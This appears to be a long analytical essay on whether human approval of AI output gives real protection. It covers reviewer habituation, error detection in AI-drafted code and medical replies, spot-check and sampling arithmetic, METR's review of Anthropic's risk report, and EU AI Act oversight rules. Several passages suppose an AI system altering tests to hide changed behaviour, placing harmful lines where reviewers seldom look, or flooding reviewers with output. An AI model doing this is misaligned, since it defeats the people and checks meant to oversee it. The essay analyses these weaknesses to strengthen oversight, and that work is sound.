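In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people in AIDev who each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. The share of approvals rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Sorting all the reviews into ten groups by the reviewer's experience gives a larger rise, from 27.9% to 42.4%, but this comparison is less safe because the most experienced groups may contain mainly the busiest reviewers.

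Comments on specific lines fell by 22% over the ten groups, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign of habituation, since people who had merely learned to trust an agent would have kept inspecting its code as closely. But better code would also lead to fewer comments. All the main agents received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, so they could not rule out this explanation.

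Approvals of human pull requests in the same projects did not rise, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which may mean they had a backlog. If so, some lacked time and others lacked attention, but the data do not show which reviewers lacked which.

However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' study of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

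Companies that sell tools for developers report much larger changes. Osmani quotes one of them, Faros AI, which tracked 22,000 developers. As their teams used AI more, the median review took 441.5% longer, and merges without any review rose by 31.3%. The review time may include waiting, as Yu and colleagues' figure does, and the rise in unreviewed merges means little without the starting level. *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026) reports a survey by the trade publication LeadDev, in which 29% of respondents said reviews take longer with AI, 24% said they save time, and 47% saw no change. Among those whose organisations still require a person to review every line of AI code, 38% were spending more time on review.

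### Reviewers who had enough time

Experiments can give people enough time to read by keeping the work short. Khojah and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 programmers as they reviewed four files each. Humans had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some sections as AI-written. Each section had the label for some participants but not for others, so any difference came from the label.

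People looked at labelled code for longer. On one 25-line section, the label increased viewing time from 25 seconds to about 40, or by 60%. It made almost no difference on very short sections. Many participants said they reviewed AI code more thoroughly, but the length of their eye jumps, which Khojah and colleagues used to measure thoroughness, did not change.

Eye jumps are a narrow measure, and the extra time may have helped people review better. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. Although they planted faults in their own files, they did not score whether anyone found them, so the experiment shows where people spent their time but not how well they reviewed.

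PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 primary care doctors answered 18 messages from fictitious patients. Each message came with an AI-drafted reply that the doctor could edit, and four of the drafts contained errors. epocrates reports that, for each error, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal with it adequately, so the detection rate was between 25% and 35%. Medical Economics reports that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply containing an error.

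The replies were short enough for the doctors to read in full, but some evidently didn't, or read them without checking. Seven to nine doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without changing a word, while 13 to 15 left the error in. At least four doctors per error must therefore have edited the draft and still missed the error. An edit is some evidence that a doctor read the draft, but poor evidence that they checked it.

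Clinicians surveyed for *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* said they verified an average of 70% of the content AI drafted for them. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, and those who had seen errors checked more. Some may sensibly focus on the passages most likely to be wrong, which the survey could not distinguish from carelessness.

Review works better in some settings. *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology in healthcare, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an AI draft described a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received, and all but the least experienced of six doctors removed the passage. One invented passage is not enough to estimate a detection rate, but both results suggest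 that people review well when they can compare a short text with something they already know, such as what they dictated or how a patient was treated.

A person who has read and understood everything may still leave an error uncorrected. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed education experts a set of student work with a deliberately wrong score. Everyone saw the same work, but the researchers randomly varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient, and whether it was labelled as coming from a person or an AI system. More than 1,300 teachers in Greece took part, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*.

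The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that when a score was too harsh, teachers' revised marks remained 22% further from the fair mark if the score was labelled as AI-generated. Teachers are experts at marking, and the items were short enough to read in full. The label could hardly have changed how difficult the work was to understand, so the difference comes from how much teachers deferred to the score or how hard they looked for a reason to change it.

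### Work that people can read but not judge

A reader who doesn't know the subject can't detect some errors. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on short functions with one planted bug each. Some of the bugs violated only an industry convention. One function, for example, divided an annual insurance premium by 365 days when the convention was to use the actual number of days, and nothing in the code shows that this is a mistake. The AI reviewers' detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how obscure the convention was.

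These tests were of models, but a human reviewer who didn't know the convention would have the same difficulty. They could read a ten-line function in a minute, and spending another hour on it wouldn't help. They would need a colleague who knows insurance, or a written statement of what the code is supposed to do.

Omissions are hard to catch for a similar reason, because a reviewer has to know what should be there. *For the record* lists them among the errors that clinicians may find most difficult to spot in AI-drafted notes. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions of information.

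Litvak's papers are long, but people wrote the originals and AI systems did the reviewing. The experiments with human reviewers described here use short messages, notes and code files. Their detection rates probably overstate what people would catch in a 200-page report, where they would also be short of time and have to remember earlier chapters.

### Testing code and spot-checking claims

Reviewers arguably don't need to read everything. Programmers can test whether code works in a few seconds without reading it, and a reader of a long report can check its most important claims against the data. People have always relied on checks of this kind, and Osmani argues that reviewers can no longer read every line carefully because there is now too much code.

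Tests can catch many ordinary faults. If an agent writes a function that sorts a list, a few good tests are better evidence that it works than an hour spent reading the code. Tests also help with code that a reviewer could not understand, if somebody knows what the correct output should be.

However, tests only cover behaviour that somebody thought to test. For example, the hidden defects in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues had all passed the visible checks. A test would also miss the insurance bug if the test's author had made the same assumption about the calendar. Code that does its job perfectly may also send a copy of the data elsewhere or do something else extra, and no test of the job itself would reveal that.

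Agents often write the tests as well. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, concludes that AI-generated tests that run and pass are still worse at detecting faults than human-written ones. Osmani warns that an agent may change what a program does and then alter the test to match. The test then passes, and a person has to read it to discover the change. Reading only the tests takes less time than reading all the code, but the time budget still has to include it.

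*Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured how detection grows with effort in spot checks. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked AI drafts based on companies' financial statements and could look up one line of a statement at a time. The table shows how many of 25 faulty drafts it caught with each number of lookups.

| Lookups allowed | Faulty drafts caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
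| 9 | 100% |

With one lookup, the model found the error 32% of the time, about twice the 15% expected from a random lookup, so it had some idea of where to look. Going from one lookup to three raised detection by only half and still missed about half of the faulty drafts, so someone who checks three claims in a report may overestimate how well they have tested it. People might do better or worse than the model.

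The experiment also gives a rule for when a full check is worth the time. It counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours lost. A full check of nine lookups takes 27 minutes and a missed error loses 600, so checking every draft is worthwhile if more than 27 ÷ 600 = 4.5% of drafts are faulty. If a missed error lost 1,000 hours, the threshold would fall to 0.045%.

A reviewer can rarely apply this rule with confidence, because it requires knowing how often the AI system makes mistakes and how much damage they do. It also assumes that the mistakes are accidental. A system that chose where to put a harmful line could put it where reviewers seldom look, and a low error rate on the checked lines would then be little evidence about the rest. Spot checks are weakest against omissions, because a reviewer can only sample claims that the report contains.

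## What carries over from consumers to overseers of AI

The research on consumers suggests a pessimistic argument about overseers, the people whose approval an AI system needs before its work or action takes effect. The argument has four premises:

1. Reading everything takes more time than people have.
2. People who cannot read everything mostly approve it anyway.
3. Their approval says little about whether the content is acceptable.
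4. Overseers of AI are in the same position as consumers.

If all four were true, requiring a person's approval would give little protection against bad AI output, but each is true only in some cases.

### Whether people have time to read

The table below includes Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's own models. The report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The table assumes 500 words a page and a reading speed of 238 words a minute.

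| Material | Time for one person to read it all | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|
| One privacy policy | 5–20 minutes | Yes |
| Every privacy policy an average user meets in a year | 113–332 hours | Hardly |
| 100 permission prompts in a day | 13 minutes | Yes |
| Anthropic's August risk report | 6.5 hours | Yes, in a working day |
| 40 agent-sized code changes in a day | 21–26 hours | No |

Consumers don't have time to read all the policies they encounter in a year, and developers who run many agents at once don't have time to review all the agents' work. According to the marketing blog Winsome Marketing, Anthropic reported that human review became the bottleneck at the company as AI wrote more of its code. But lack of time can't explain why people approve dangerous commands, because a day's approval prompts take minutes to read.

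The employer also partly decides how much time an overseer has. An employer who asks one person to supervise 30 agents has in effect decided that most of the code will go unread.

### Whether people approve what they have not read

Nine in ten older adults accepted NameDrop's privacy policy, and Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. People approve less often when they review code or plans. Most of the code reviews that Yu and colleagues studied were not approvals, and larger changes were less likely to be merged. Claude Code's users send back 39% of plans.

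These results are consistent with people choosing whatever has the least downside for them. A consumer who refuses a policy loses the service, and a developer who refuses a prompt delays their own work. A software maintainer who ignores a stranger's 300-line change loses little, and the change stays out of the project until someone acts on it.

If so, the default matters a great deal. A shortage of time leads to a queue when work waits until somebody has reviewed it, but to unread approvals when one quick click releases it.

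### How much an approval shows

An approval is evidence that something is harmless only if people approve harmful things less often than harmless ones:

odds that an approved item is harmful = odds before review × (share of harmful items approved ÷ share of harmless items approved)

Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. Claude Code's users approve about 97% of all prompts, nearly all of them presumably harmless. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.89. If two prompts in every 1,000 are dangerous before review, about 1.8 in every 1,000 approved prompts are dangerous too. (The two rates come from different groups of people, so this is only a rough estimate.)

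Approvals were more informative in Yan's experiment, where people approved 94% of the required actions and 40% of the unrequested ones. Unrequested actions therefore fell from 39% of all actions before review to 21% of those approved.

Someone who never opens a document gives the same answer whatever it contains, so the ratio is 1 and their approval is no evidence about the content. For people who read the document, the ratio depends on how many problems they recognise and refuse. The pessimistic argument is therefore right about unopened policies and nearly right about shell commands, but too strong for short descriptions in plain language.

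### How overseers differ from consumers

Overseers have several advantages over consumers. Many are paid for their time, and many have training. A doctor or an engineer may also be liable for what they sign. A developer can refuse a long code change and ask for a shorter one, an option consumers don't have with a social network's contract. Overseers can also use tools, such as tests for code or a second AI system that looks for faults.

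Pay and training alone do little to make overseers careful. Anthropic's professional testers approved most of the dangerous commands. For each error in the AI-drafted replies, most of the doctors who checked them left it in. But mistakes had no real consequences in either experiment, so people who are liable for their mistakes may be more careful than these results suggest.

Consumers have some protection that overseers lack, because courts in many countries refuse to enforce grossly unfair terms. A consumer who accepts such a term without reading it may therefore not be bound by it. But if an overseer approves a command without reading it and the agent deletes a folder, a court can't restore the folder.

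A company also gives the same terms to millions of people and often keeps them for months, so a journalist who finds a bad clause can help all of them. But an agent writes new commands and code for each task, and perhaps only one person sees them. An agent's model may have a good reputation, but that reflects its usual performance and is little help in spotting a rare bad command. Companies often replace models too, so a reputation may not last.

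Skipping a document is also riskier when its contents are new. Nearly a third of the students who skipped agreements told Plaut and Bartlett that the agreements are all the same, which is at least partly true. But in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI commentator who regularly reads risk reports, describes almost all of the material in them as new.

The system under review also determines how much there is to read. Companies choose the length of their policies too, but an agent can easily produce hundreds of lines for every task. Agents' code changes are typically about four times as long as people's. That is enough to overwhelm a reviewer even if the system isn't hiding anything, and a system that was hiding something could write even more.

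A consumer who skips reading a contract mostly risks their own money and data, so they can reasonably decide that it isn't worth ten minutes of their time, valued at 71 cents. An overseer has to consider the harm to everyone affected, because their approval often exists to protect other people, such as patients or customers.

### Whether one careful reader can protect everyone

In theory, a few careful buyers could make a seller offer everyone fair terms, but far too few software shoppers open the agreement for this to work. The idea is more promising for public reports on AI, because everyone gets the same text and specialists read it.

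The evaluator METR found an understatement in Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the company's public claim that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in a private version that METR also read. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

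The difference matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

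Members of the public could not have discovered this by reading more carefully. A patient reader can find a bad term in a contract because the contract contains the terms themselves, but a risk report describes facts outside the document. A sentence in the report can be literally true (1.97 is less than 2) and still mislead. METR needed the private version to see how uncertain the company was.

The review also took far more time than a full reading. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for just over 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews. At 40 hours a week, that is about 1,100 hours, or 170 times as long as it takes to read the report once. Only part of this time went into reviewing the report, because METR was also measuring how fast Anthropic's research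 was speeding up.

The public then has to trust METR. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

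Other parts of the report got a lighter review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it redacted nothing.

A regulator can demand information that METR had to negotiate for. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July, gives the AI Office this power over certain AI systems. The office's officials can inspect premises, copy records and order companies to explain their systems.

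Even with full access, METR didn't publish its review until 5 November, 12 weeks after the risk report came out. That is soon enough to correct a public document and perhaps influence the next one, but far too late to stop a harmful command. One careful reader can therefore help with documents that many people rely on for months, but not with a prompt that one developer sees for eight seconds.

### Fewer decisions, shorter texts and specific questions

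Overseers could make fewer, larger decisions, such as approving one plan instead of 100 commands. Many developers already work roughly this way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) draws on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. In a typical session, people made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it.

The weakness of approving a whole plan is that an agent can carry out a sensible plan with a harmful command. Like a single click on a whole contract, a single approval also doesn't show which parts the person considered. In Yan's experiment, people who saw fewer prompts were no better at catching unrequested actions.

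Overseers could also limit how much they accept for review. Someone with an hour to spare can read about 14,000 words and could send back anything longer. The limit has to cover the total, because an agent can split a 302-line change into four smaller ones without reducing the reading. A developer who reviews code for six hours a day at 460 lines an hour can cover 2,760 lines, or about nine changes of that size. If the developer's agents produce 40 changes a day, an employer who enforced this limit would lose most of their output.

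A length limit on reports forces the author to leave things out, and the author may be the AI system under review. A shorter text can also give readers false confidence, as the British phone contract did when researchers cut it by half.

An approval would be more informative if the overseer had to answer specific questions before a command runs. These could include which files the command will delete, or whether it sends any data outside the company. Unlike a click, a correct answer is some evidence that the overseer understands the command.

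However, questions only cover dangers that somebody thought of in advance, and an overseer may copy the answers from the agent's explanation. An overseer who understands a request may also still approve it, as Javed and Shehab found with people responding to app requests.

### Independent checkers

A second AI system can read everything the overseer has no time for. Anthropic's automatic check stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the test, but checkers do worse on subtler faults. Winsome Marketing reports that Anthropic's automated code reviewer catches about a third of bugs before they reach the company's products.

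Adding a second checker helps only if it catches things the first one misses. Suppose each misses 11% of harmful items. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1.2% of harmful items get past both (0.11 × 0.11), but if they miss exactly the same items, 11% still do.

A checker built on the same model as the system under review is more likely to share that system's blind spots. In about two pages of the August risk report, Claude reviews Anthropic's assessment of the risk that Claude models are misaligned. Claude may find mistakes in that assessment, but it isn't an independent reviewer.

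An independent summary can also miss things. Anyone who approves something based on a summary or an automatic check is trusting the system that produced it, so somebody needs to measure how reliable that system is.

### Planted test items

An employer can test reviewers, whether people or AI systems, by mixing known harmful items into their ordinary work and counting how many they refuse. This measures the detection rate directly, whereas approval rates and reading times are only indirect evidence of it. The employer also has to count how many harmless items each reviewer refuses, because a reviewer who refused everything would get a perfect score.

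Measuring a reviewer's detection rate precisely takes many test items. If a reviewer stops 12 of 20 harmful test items, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Even a reviewer who stops all 20 could be missing up to one harmful item in seven. If one prompt in 100 is a test and a developer sees 100 prompts a day, collecting 20 results takes 20 working days.

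Planted items may also be easier to spot than real ones, especially once reviewers learn what they look like, and the measured rate would then be too high. The employer also has to make sure that a missed item does no damage, as Anthropic did in its test.

### Random sampling

A reviewer who can read only part of a text can choose that part at random. If the bad passages are scattered and the reviewer recognises every one they read, then:

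chance of finding at least one bad passage = 1 − (1 − share read)^(number of bad passages)

An overseer who reads a random 5% of a text has a 5% chance of finding its only bad passage. If the text has 20 scattered bad passages, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

| Bad passages in the text | Reading 5% | Reading 20% | Reading 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
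| 5 | 23% | 67% | 97% |
| 20 | 64% | 99% | over 99% |

Reviewers miss some of the bad passages they read, so the real chances are lower. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people caught 39% of hidden defects. A reviewer with that detection rate who reads 5% of a text has about a 2% chance (0.05 × 0.39) of catching any given bad passage. The chance of finding at least one of 20 then falls from 64% to about 33%. Clustering lowers it too. If all 20 are on the same page, a reviewer who reads 5% of the pages has only a 5% chance of reaching them.

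If reviewers choose passages by hand, an AI system could hide a harmful line where they seldom look. Random sampling prevents this, provided reviewers draw the sample after the work is finished and the system can't predict it.

Sampling is also a good way to estimate how common faults are. If 5% of items were faulty, a careful reviewer who checked 60 at random would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of finding no faults. A clean sample of 60 is therefore good evidence that fewer than 5% are faulty.

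Reading five per cent of a report is a poor way to find a single serious problem. For the August risk report, that is about nine pages, which take 20 minutes to read. If one sentence in the report were misleading, the reader would have a one in 20 chance of seeing it. Even a reader who saw a sentence like "not yet by a factor of 2" might not know that anything was wrong.

### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

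Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used to assess job applicants. Companies that supply these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. For some systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

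None of these requirements applies yet. The July amendment postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The amendment also relaxed a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI, so companies now only have to take measures to support staff training in AI.

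Article 14 sets no minimum reading time, maximum workload or required detection rate, so a company could train an overseer, give them a stop button and still send them more output than they can read. A regulator could argue that such oversight isn't effective, but would have no numerical threshold in the Article to apply. The European Commission has to publish guidelines on applying these requirements, and could use them to recommend planted tests and workload limits.
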